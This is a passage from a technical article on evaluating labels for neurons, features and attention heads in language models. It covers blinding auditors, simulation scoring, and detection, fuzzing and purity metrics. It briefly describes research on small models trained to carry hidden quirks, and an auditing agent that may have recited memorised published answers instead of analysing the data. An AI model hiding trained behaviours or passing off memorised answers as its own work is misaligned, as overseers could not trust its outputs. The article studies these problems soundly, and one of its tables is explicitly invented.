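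A sharper test would give the agent one head's true results labelled with another head's number. If the explanation fitted the head with that number better than it fitted the results, the agent would be relying on memory.

Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in the second model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

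### Testing groups by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. One set of weights in a head, called KQ, determines which tokens the head attends to, and another, called OV, determines what it copies from them. The test swaps each set separately and measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when nothing changes. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

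d(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. Scores run from −1 to 1. The table shows averages for the five circuits tested in this way. The last column is the rank correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the published groups.

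| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

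The published groups scored well above random ones, and in four of the five circuits, groupings closer to the published ones tended to score higher. But the test checks only which heads belong together, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the score. It also doesn't guard against memorization. An agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 Small would score 0.21, far above the actual agent's average. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that solves only some of the problems they found.

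### A second reader who sees the first label

The audit in *ICA Lens* had a different weakness, in that the auditor saw each label before testing it. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions along which activations are far from normally distributed. Expert annotators examined 150 randomly chosen directions from three language models and gave 127 of them high-confidence labels. A second expert then read each of these labels and the evidence for it, wrote some prompts that should activate the direction and some that shouldn't, ran them and scored the label from 0 to 10.

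The second expert supported 121 of the 127 labels, partly supported six and rejected none. Of the 127, 112 scored at least 8.

These prompts gave the auditor a real chance to find errors. The first annotators had used similar ones. For the label "After", the direction's score had a magnitude of 22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" but only 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". A completely wrong label would probably have failed such a test.

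The second expert read each label before choosing the prompts, so a partly wrong label was more likely to survive. Someone who has just read "After" will naturally compare sentences with and without that word and may not think to try "since" or "afterwards". The revised labels mostly kept the original idea and made it more precise, as when "Gaming language" became "video-game discourse". This could mean the first labels were right or that they steered the second expert, and the audit can't show which.

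The verdicts weren't independent of the first label, so zero rejections out of 127 doesn't give a valid upper bound on the true rejection rate. If they had been independent, the rate would be below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. The audit also left out the 15 labels with medium or low confidence, where errors were more likely.

In a blinded version, the second expert would label all the directions from the evidence alone. A third person would then judge whether pairs of labels described the same thing, without knowing which pairs came from the same direction and which were deliberately mismatched.

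Other researchers have blinded their judges, although none of these studies is a like-for-like comparison with *ICA Lens*. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, planted falsehoods in prompts to an Italian language model. They then removed the direction for the false word from the model's activations, which restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. Two blind annotators rated the outcomes independently and agreed on 84% of the yes-or-no ratings. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

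κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators' kappa of 0.68, with 84% observed agreement, implies a chance agreement of about 50%, since (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68. On a five-level scale, kappa was 0.54. The disagreement helps show how clear the outcomes were, and it might not have appeared if the second annotator had seen the first one's ratings.

Blinding also makes an unwelcome result more believable. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), language model judges rated 25 features each from a standard autoencoder and two versions of the more compact design that the paper proposes. Anonymous codes hid which autoencoder each feature came from. The judges found a concept in all 25 features from the standard autoencoder, 24 from the larger compact version and 21 from the smaller one.

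In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used both blinded and unblinded scoring. They trained small language models to have hidden quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tested whether interpretability methods could reveal them. For two methods, a language model that didn't know the quirk wrote a hypothesis, and a judge, which did know the quirk, graded it. For the other two, they scored by looking directly for words related to the known quirk.

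The team measured how often the scoring found a quirk that wasn't there by applying each quirk's judge to models trained to have a different quirk. Activation oracles, a blinded method, produced very few false hits. For the logit lens, an unblinded method, many of the real results were no better than the false hits. Knowing the answer may have inflated the unblinded scores, but the methods differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test blinding.

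### Suggestions and imagined patterns

The evidence is better on people who see a model's suggestion before they answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw tags suggested by a language model. The table shows the results for 200 quotes from New York, with five workers per quote and suggestions from GPT-4.

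| | No suggestions | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's tags that at least three workers chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions, one of which disclosed that they came from AI. GPT-4's F1 score rose only because the workers' answers had moved towards GPT-4's tags, which were the same in both columns. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident but no faster. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19.

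Some suggestions may have improved the workers' answers, because the unassisted majority wasn't necessarily right about such subjective themes. But the assisted workers could no longer provide an independent check on GPT-4. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. An auditor judging whether a label fits a set of passages faces a similarly subjective task, so it's worth hiding the first label until the auditor has written their own.

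Language models can also see relationships in data that contains none. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models and about 100 people per task some classic psychology tests. In one, the models and people read 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from one of the groups. Both groups had the same proportion of good behaviour (18 good to 8 bad, and 9 to 4). People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, and the models chose it 15% of the time on average.

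Preferring the larger group may be reasonable, since there is more evidence for its good record. If every true rate of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand, the best estimates are 19/28 (0.68) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.67) for the smaller one. Mai and colleagues also ran a version in which the larger group had the worse record, at 16 to 8. The estimates are then 17/26 (0.65) for the larger group and 10/15 (0.67) for the smaller one. The four models tested still preferred the larger group, and three of them preferred the larger company in a similar task.

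In another test, people and models rated whether two events were connected, on a scale where 4 meant "uncertain". With ambiguous evidence, people gave an average rating of 4.3 and the models 5.4. Mai and colleagues retested four of the models with clearer evidence. Ratings fell to about 2.6 with added evidence against a connection and rose to between 6.6 and 7.0 with direct evidence for one. The models could tell strong evidence from weak but read too much into ambiguous cases. An explainer given loosely related passages also has ambiguous evidence, and a hypothesis in the prompt gives it a pattern it could read into them. However, none of these tests involved labelling, and the newest model was GPT-5.2.

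Mai and colleagues sorted sparse autoencoder features into categories such as analytical reasoning to explain the models' behaviour. GPT-4o suggested the categories after seeing the task context, and human experts saw its suggestions before deciding. Both steps could have biased the labels, so the experts' approval is weak evidence for the categories, though they may be right.

### Measuring the effect of naming the hypothesis

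The most direct test of hypothesis bias would be to have the same explainer label the same units with and without the hypothesis in its prompt. No one seems to have published such an experiment for neurons, features or experts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A good design would independently vary whether the prompt names the hypothesis and whether the evidence is real. Suppose a researcher picks 400 features at random. Half the prompts include the sentence "This feature may be related to deception". The real evidence consists of passages that activate the feature. In the shuffled evidence, each passage comes from a different feature, so the passages look normal but share no pattern. The explainer labels each feature under all four conditions, in a fresh session each time, and may answer "no clear pattern". A grader who sees only the labels then records which ones mention deception.

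The numbers in this table are invented.

| Labels that mention deception | Hypothesis hidden | Hypothesis named | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real passages | 18% | 34% | 16 points |
| Shuffled passages | 3% | 15% | 12 points |

The shuffled passages have no common pattern to find, so the 12-point rise comes from suggestion. The 16-point rise on real passages is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may have helped the explainer notice a pattern it would otherwise have missed. The four-point difference measures this help only if suggestion is equally strong in both rows, and a clear pattern in the real passages may weaken it.

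Held-out text can show whether naming the hypothesis made the labels better or worse. Suppose that, across 400 features, naming it added deception to the labels of 70 and removed it from six, a net change of 64, or 16 percentage points. For each of the 70 features, the researcher tests the labels written with and without the hypothesis on new passages. If the label written without it scores higher for 50 of them, naming the hypothesis mostly made these labels worse.

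Labelling the same features under every condition also makes the estimate more precise. With b features gaining the concept, c losing it and n in total, the standard error of the change is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

The standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 20 points. Using separate groups of 400 features for the two prompts would widen the interval to about 10 to 22 points.

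Two more conditions would make the result easier to interpret. Repeating the prompt without the hypothesis would show how much labels change from run to run. Naming an irrelevant hypothesis, such as one about the weather, would show whether any suggestion makes the labels worse. The same design works for scorers and auditors if the researcher varies what the instructions reveal to them.

### Building blinding into the files

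Telling an auditor to ignore what it knows is weak protection. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent such an instruction, but its analyses didn't show whether it had complied. Leaving the information out of the files the auditor receives is safer.

A script can produce two files for each audit. The auditor gets the first, and someone who isn't involved in the audit keeps the second.

| Auditor's file | Key file |
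|---|---|
| A random code for each unit, such as K7Q2 | Model, layer and index |
| Passages with the active tokens marked | Reason for picking the unit |
| Activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10 | Original activations |
| The label, if the task is to judge one | Whether the label is real or shuffled, and who wrote it |
| Instructions and an answer form | Hypothesis and experimental condition |

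The script should put the units in random order and give each one the same number of passages. If the audit compares autoencoders, the activations should be rescaled, because a typical value of 3 in one and 40 in another would reveal which is which. File names, folder names and creation dates can also reveal the condition. An auditor that is an agent should have no access to the key file or to the web, where it could look up the unit's published label. Well-known example sentences also need replacing, since a model may recognise the Mary and John sentence even if it isn't told the task's name.

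The instructions can also reveal the hypothesis. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that defining some categories in more detail than others can make them seem more important. If the instructions define "deception" in a paragraph and every other category in a line, the auditor can guess that the project is about deception.

The auditor should submit every answer before anyone opens the key file. If the researcher also wants help refining the first labels, the researcher can send them to the auditor in a separate file after the independent answers are stored.

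Finally, the researcher can ask the auditor to guess each unit's condition. With 100 units and two equally common conditions, chance alone produces 60 or more correct guesses less than 3% of the time, so a result that high suggests something revealed the conditions. The files may contain a flaw that reveals them, or one method's labels may be so much better that the auditor can recognise them. Asking the auditor to explain each guess helps to tell which.

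## Simulation scoring step by step

Once a researcher has a label and some held-out passages, they score the label against the passages. Bills and colleagues did this by simulation, in which the scorer, called a simulator, predicts the unit's activation on every token. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the approach as standard for both neurons and features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, still include it among their four measures, although they found that a feature's score hardly carried over from one random draw of passages to another.

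### From passages to a label

Bills and colleagues ran 64-token passages through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded every neuron's activation on each token. Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 passages, while Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report 60,000 in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron, Bills and colleagues took the 20 passages with the highest activations and showed five of them to the explainer, GPT-4.

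Activations have a different range in every neuron, so the team converted them to a common scale:

s = 10 × max(0, a) / a_max

Here a is the activation and a_max is the highest value the neuron reached on any passage. Negative activations become 0, and the rest become whole numbers. If a neuron's highest activation is 8, an activation of 0.3 gives 0.375, which becomes 0, so the explainer receives the same value for this weak activation as for none at all.

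The prompt lists the tokens one per line, each followed by its number. It gives a few demonstrations from other neurons, with labels that researchers wrote, before the neuron being labelled. In one demonstration, "together" has a 3, "ness" a 7 and "town" a 1, and the label is "phrases related to community". When fewer than a fifth of the tokens in a passage have a number above zero, the prompt lists those tokens again on their own, which helped GPT-4 focus on them.

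Lee and colleagues thought this layout was hard to follow, and it used about four times as many tokens as the plain text. They tried showing the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The new layout raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, but made no significant difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

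### Predicting each token

The simulator, which was also GPT-4, receives the label and a new passage without its activations. Its task is to assume that the label is accurate and complete, and to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. Bills and colleagues didn't simply take the most likely number. They calculated an expected value from the probabilities that the simulator gave to all eleven:

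p = Σ k × P(k), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

P(k) is the probability of the number k, rescaled so that the eleven probabilities add up to 1. If the simulator gives 50% to 0, 20% to 8 and 30% to 10, the prediction is 4.6. An unsure simulator can therefore make an intermediate prediction.

Predicting one token at a time is slow because each token needs its own run of the simulator. The team instead handled the whole passage in one run, with a prompt that lists every token and puts the word "unknown" where its activation would go. The researcher then reads off the probability of each number at each of those places. The demonstrations in the prompt switch from "unknown" to real numbers at a random point, so a number is a plausible continuation anywhere in the list.

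### Calibration and the correlation score

The researcher now has two lists of numbers, the real activations a and the predictions p, each with one entry per token across all the scoring passages. The score is the Pearson correlation r between them, calculated as in the "musical instruments" example but over tokens instead of whole passages.

The predictions run from 0 to 10 while the real activations have their own scale, so Bills and colleagues also calibrated the predictions:

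calibrated prediction = ā + r × (σ_a / σ_p) × (p − p̄)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of the two lists, and σ_a and σ_p are their standard deviations. The calibrated predictions have the same average as the real activations and a standard deviation r times as large. No other linear scaling gives a smaller squared error. The calibrated predictions explain a share r² of the variance, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64% and a score of 0.5 to 25%. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an irrelevant label scores about 0. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which also evaluates descriptions by simulation, points out that reducing activations to "active" or "inactive" would lose information.

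This example uses a simplified version of the earlier "stop" feature, which is active only after "don't" but has the overly broad label "the word 'stop'". The test text has ten tokens, counting "Don't" as one.

| Token | Don't | stop | now | . | The | bus | stop | was | empty | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

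The averages are 1 and 2, and the correlation is 80 / √(90 × 160), or 0.67. The label gets a respectable score although half the activations it predicts are wrong. Calibration turns both predictions of 10 into 5 and leaves the zeros unchanged, because 5 is the best single guess for a "stop" that has a 50% chance of activating the feature. If the bus stop is missing from the test text, the same label scores 1.00.

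### What the choice of passages rewards

The "stop" example comes from a real neuron that responded to "don't stop". Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers, found it and was the first on the team to notice that the labels were too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues later wrote in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that a label covering every "stop" gets a high simulation score for this neuron, and that the score depends disproportionately on recall.

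The formula itself doesn't favour recall. When a unit is rarely active and all its activations are about equally strong, a yes-or-no label has a correlation close to

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

so low precision costs as much as low recall. A label that covers every activation can score 0.8 with a precision of 0.64, which means that 36% of the activations it predicts don't happen. The bias towards recall comes from the scoring passages, which usually contain many strong activations and few near misses.

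Suppose "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, and one in ten of those occurrences follows "don't". The table shows what the label "the word 'stop'" would score on different sets of 64-token passages and on a large random sample of text.

| Scoring set | Active "stop" | Inactive "stop" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five top-activating passages | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Five top-activating and five random passages | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |
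| The same mix, with one bus stop by chance | 5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| One million tokens of random text | 10 | 90 | 0.32 |

When the scoring set has only top-activating passages, a label scores well if it picks out the right tokens within them. The set has no passages where the unit stays inactive throughout, so being too broad lowers a label's score only a little.

Random passages better show how well the label works on ordinary text, but only in large numbers. The "stop" feature is active on one token in 100,000, so a set of ten random passages would include an active token less than 1% of the time. Without one, every real activation is zero and the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by zero.

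A mixed set guarantees some strong activations and includes some ordinary text, but it also lets a label score well just by naming the topic. Suppose a feature is active on half the tokens in five recipes and inactive in five random passages. If the label is "recipes" and the simulator predicts 10 for every token in a recipe, the score is 0.58, although the label doesn't indicate which recipe tokens activate the feature. On the recipes alone, the predictions would all be the same, so the score would be undefined.

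In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) adapted the OpenAI method to sparse autoencoder features. For most of their results, they scored each label on a mixed set of five top-activating and five random passages, 640 tokens in total. They regard random text as the better test in principle, but expected small random samples to underestimate the true correlation because strong activations are rare. Like Bills and colleagues, they found much lower scores on random passages. Their features still scored higher than alternatives such as single coordinates and random directions, especially in early layers.

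The random passages had to include some variation in the feature's activation. For a sparse feature, this means each passage needed at least one active token. A passage about a bus stop would qualify only if it also contained "don't stop", so the test almost never includes the text most likely to show that the label is too broad.

Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific, and they note that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator is extremely expensive. In the invented corpus, a researcher would need to simulate about 156 random passages to find one "stop". Bills and colleagues used a cheaper method to improve the label itself. They had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, ran them through the subject model, and had GPT-4 revise the label based on the activations, which raised the scores. For the "stop" neuron,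 a sentence about a bus stop would be an obvious counterexample to try.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, 6,400 in each of 48 layers. It reported that just over 1,000 of the labels, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues give the average score as 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger subject models. OpenAI described most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Huang and colleagues later tested the most confident labels with a different method and found high error rates.

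Some neurons may score low because no short label could describe them. Bills and colleagues tested this idea by searching for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718 on mixed passages, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Using neurons as units therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty, although the comparison favours the new directions because the procedure was designed to raise their scores.

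Human contractors also wrote labels as a baseline for GPT-4's. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's labels were worse, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the same result as very close to the average human quality, so the gap was probably small. Neither set of labels scored well in absolute terms. The comparison also depends on GPT-4 as the simulator, because it simulated activations from both sets and may have done so more accurately from its own phrasing than from a contractor's.

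In a separate check, contractors rated and ranked five labels for a neuron after seeing the same passages and activations that the simulator had been tested on. They tended to prefer the labels with higher scores, which is evidence against the concern that a label might help GPT-4 predict activations in a way that a person couldn't follow. But because the contractors judged the labels on the scoring passages, this check was no better than simulation at revealing labels that fail on other text. OpenAI warns that a high-scoring label could do very poorly on text unlike the scoring passages, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism that produces the activations.

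Researchers can investigate some of these limits with the released data. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the files for each neuron include its top-activating passages, random samples from several parts of its activation range, and completely random passages. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that the data contained an error because the team had run GPT-2 with a slightly different activation function from the original. In GPT-2 Small, the median error in the activations was 0.009, and one in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. OpenAI said that the model's behaviour was very similar with either function.

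### Putting the simulated activations into the model

Correlation treats an error of a given size in the same way on every token, but some errors may matter much more to the subject model than others. To measure this, Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the calibrated predictions while GPT-2 was running. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for the resulting ablation score, which in simpler notation is

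ablation score = 1 − D_sim / D_mean

D_sim is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it produces with the simulated activations. D_mean is the same measure with the neuron's activation fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations left the model's next-token probabilities unchanged, and 0 means that they did no better than the fixed average.

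Labels with a higher correlation had higher ablation scores on average. But labels with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only about 0.6 on mixed passages and 0.3 on random ones. On random passages, substituting these labels' simulated activations disturbed the model about 70% as much as substituting a constant.

This result is worse than the correlation suggests. For small changes in a neuron's activation, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If the model were equally sensitive to the neuron on every token, a simulation with a correlation of 0.9 would remove 0.9², or 81%, of the disturbance. The lower figures could mean that the simulator made its errors on tokens where the neuron's exact value mattered most. Or large changes could do less damage than the square rule implies, which would make the constant look better by comparison.

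The team used correlation for the rest of its work because it was much simpler to compute. Even a perfect ablation score would not explain the neuron's causal role, because any label that predicts the activations exactly would score 1, whatever the model uses the neuron for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences. The label "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

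### Is the label wrong or the simulator?

A simulator that misapplies a good label can also produce a low score. The next table compares two labels under two simulators, using the ten tokens from the earlier example. One simulator applies the label exactly, and the other applies it to the current token without using the words before it.

| Label | Follows the label exactly | Ignores earlier words |
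|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 1.00 | 0.67 |

With the second simulator, the correct label scores no better than the broad one. A researcher who saw only the 0.67 score would not know whether to rewrite the label or change the simulator. The simulator's weakness is plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues note that language models in 2023 sometimes struggled to find patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

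A simulator can also raise the score of a bad label. Given the broad label, it might predict 10 for the first "stop" and 5 for the second because it treats commands as a more likely trigger than bus stops. The label would then score 0.88, partly because of a distinction the simulator added.

Comparing simulation scores with human ratings doesn't show whether the scores are accurate. In the study by Lee and colleagues, five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. The neurons they rated had labels that scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, and GPT-4's labels from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.4. New labels for neurons chosen in the same way had an average simulation score of only 0.23 with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. The raters may have been too generous to labels that looked right, or the simulator may have been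 too weak to use them. Some of the fall from OpenAI's scores was also to be expected, because neurons chosen for their high scores tend to include some that scored high by chance.

Researchers can measure a simulator's error directly by testing it on a unit whose rule they know. For example, they can write a short program that outputs 10 on "stop" after "don't" and 0 on everything else, then give the simulator the correct label and some text. Because the label is correct by design, any score below 1 is due to the simulator. Bills and colleagues built artificial neurons like this, called "neuron puzzles", though mainly to test explainers. Testing a simulator on rules for single words, preceding words and broader topics would show which kinds of label it can't use. On real neurons, Bills and colleagues found that larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance.

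### Later simulators

The first changes were mostly practical. Calculating an expected value requires the simulator's probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5 as the simulator, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. In both cases, the explainer could be a stronger model than the simulator that interpreted its labels.

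OpenAI later added a version to its public code that needs no probabilities. The simulator copies out the passage and writes a number beside each token. This loses the intermediate predictions. A simulator evenly split between 0 and 10 for the bus stop must output one or the other, so the broad label scores either 0.67 or 1.00, whereas an expected value of 5 would give 0.88. The simulator is also given the whole passage before it starts, including words that GPT-2 had not yet processed when it computed the activation. If the copy contains a mistake, the code sets every prediction for that passage to zero, which lowers the label's score.

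Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as a simulator because prompted simulators, which needed large models and long prompts, were too slow for them. The fine-tuned model outputs an activation from 0 to 10 at each token position, given only the label and the passage. The first stage of training used about 2,100 neurons, with labels picked at random from the explainer's attempts. The second used another 2,000 neurons, each with only the label that the first-stage simulator had scored highest. Simulation for the whole project took 2,891 GPU hours and cost about $5,200.

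In the comparison with human labels, the untrained simulator was a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, prompted in the 2023 style. Both simulators received the same labels and passages.

| Labels written by | Fine-tuned 8B simulator | Prompted 70B simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.34 |

Changing the simulator moved the scores by more than 0.2, while the difference between machine and human labels was at most 0.06. A score of 0.6 from one study therefore can't be compared with a score of 0.4 from another unless both used the same simulator. The average of 0.151 for GPT-2 XL is even harder to compare with these figures, because the subject model and the passages also differed.

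The trained simulator may score higher without reading labels any better. It could have learned which tokens tend to activate neurons in general. It could also have learned to predict a strong activation somewhere in each passage, which was usually right because 20 of the 25 test passages for each neuron were top-activating ones. Neither habit depends on the label, and the first training stage may have encouraged both, because when a randomly picked label is poor, the simulator can reduce its error by relying on the text instead. Giving the trained simulator shuffled labels would measure how much of its score comes from such habits.

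Choi and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that training may teach a simulator to use connections between labels and activations that people can't see. A label could then score well without helping a human reader. They suggest collecting people's predictions of activations from a label and training the simulator to match those. The simulator's scores might be lower, since people would also misjudge some tokens, but would be a better guide to what a person can learn from the label.

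## Detection, fuzzing and choosing among metrics

Simulation is slow and expensive, so Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that check only whether a label helps a reader tell passages that activate the unit from passages that don't. They argue that these tests lose little information about sparse autoencoder features. A feature is zero on nearly all text, so most of its variation comes from whether it is active at all.

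### Questions about passages and words

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five unmarked passages in random order. It returns 1 for each passage that it predicts contains the feature and 0 for the others. The correct answer is 1 if the unit is active on any token in the passage.

In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer returns a 1 only if every marked token fits the label. The marked tokens are the ones that activated the unit in correctly marked passages, and other tokens in the rest. For feature 4127 and the label "musical instruments", marking "violin" in a passage is correct, and marking "train" in the same passage is incorrect. The choice of wrong tokens can reveal whether a passage is correctly marked, whatever the label.

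Detection tests whether a label identifies the passages that activate a feature, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the activating words. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The scorer could match a marked "is" to the label, but such verbs occur in most passages, so the label did little to show which passages activated the feature. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 in fuzzing but 0.19 in simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to predict which part of each link activated the feature.

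*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) grades the scorer's answers by accuracy, the share that are correct, while van der Ben and colleagues use the area under the ROC curve. When the scorer answers only yes or no, that area equals balanced accuracy, which equals plain accuracy if the test has as many active passages as inactive ones. The choice of metric matters when the numbers are unequal. With nine inactive passages for every active one, a scorer that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

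### Embedding scores and purity

Embedding scoring compares the label's vector with each passage's, so it needs no answers from a scorer. The embedding model receives the label with an instruction to retrieve related sentences. Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter model and found no significant improvement with a 7-billion-parameter model.

Embedding scoring gives higher scores to labels that share a topic with the active passages. The label for a feature active on "plus" and similar connecting words scored 0.73 in simulation but 0.43 by embedding, because a sentence containing "plus" can be about anything. A label about words that indicate movement or progression scored 0.74 by embedding but 0.04 in simulation. Most of the active passages mentioned motion, but the simulator predicted activation on the wrong words.

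Purity, one of the four scores that Puri and colleagues introduced, reverses the prediction. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (clearly). The researcher discards the passages rated 1, ranks the rest by the unit's activation and calculates the average precision:

AP = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) × P_n

The sum runs over cut-offs from the highest activation down to the lowest. P_n is the share of passages at or above the nth cut-off that fit the label, and R_n is the share of all label-fitting passages that are at or above that cut-off.

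Five of the ten passages in the table for feature 4127 are about instruments. The three passages with the highest activations all fit the label, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 3/5. The trumpet and drum passages are included only when the cut-off reaches zero, where all ten passages are included and precision is 0.5. Purity is therefore 3/5 × 1 + 2/5 × 0.5, or 0.80. If the passage about burglaries had an activation of 9 instead of 2, purity would fall to 0.58.

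Random guessing gives an average precision of about the share of passages that fit the label, so a purity of 0.6 can be good or worthless depending on that share. The label "any text at all" gets a perfect purity of 1. Discarding passages with middle ratings, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also does, makes the test easier. For example, a passage about an orchestra that names no instrument would probably be rated 1 and dropped.

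### Cost and agreement with human ratings

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each at the prices of the time. They also asked people to rate how well labels described passages, from 1 ("not related") to 4 ("describes the activation of the tokens"). The ratings covered 81 labels and 700 passages. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the scores and these ratings, which measures how similarly the two rank the labels.

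| Score | What the scorer produces | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Yes or no for each marked passage | $676 | $6,200 | 0.69 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | A number for each token | $3,600 | $31,500 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Yes or no for each passage | $588 | $5,500 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Probability of the passage's text | – | – | 0.34 |
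| Embedding | A vector for each text | about $50, with a small embedding model | – | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures how much the label helps a language model predict the passage, compared with the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". If a provider hides the model's probabilities, simulation has to run one token at a time, which would cost $18,700 with Llama. Paulo and colleagues give no price for purity, but it needs only one short rating per passage, so it should cost about as much as detection. EleutherAI separately estimated in 2024 that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

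Fuzzing's lead over detection is uncertain. With 81 labels, the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations with human judgement are roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. The rating scale also favoured fuzzing, because it gave the top mark to labels that described which tokens were active. Judging passages one at a time makes it hard to notice that a label is too broad. The correlations are better evidence that the first three scores follow human judgement more closely than surprisal and embedding do than of this lead.

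The scores that take less compute than simulation aren't interchangeable. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation, compared with 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score and keeping embedding for a first rough sort.

### Random negatives and near misses

How hard a test is depends largely on its inactive passages, which researchers call negatives. Suppose ten passages activate feature 4127, six about violins or cellos and four about guitars. The table shows how three labels would score in detection if the scorer applied them exactly. The random negatives are ten passages about weather, cooking and share prices, and the near misses are ten about trumpets, drums and flutes.

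| Label | Random negatives | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| "musical instruments" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "string instruments" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "violins and cellos" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With random negatives, the label that is too broad ties with the correct one. If near misses replace the random negatives while the labels and active passages stay the same, the broad label scores no better than guessing and falls below the label that is too narrow.

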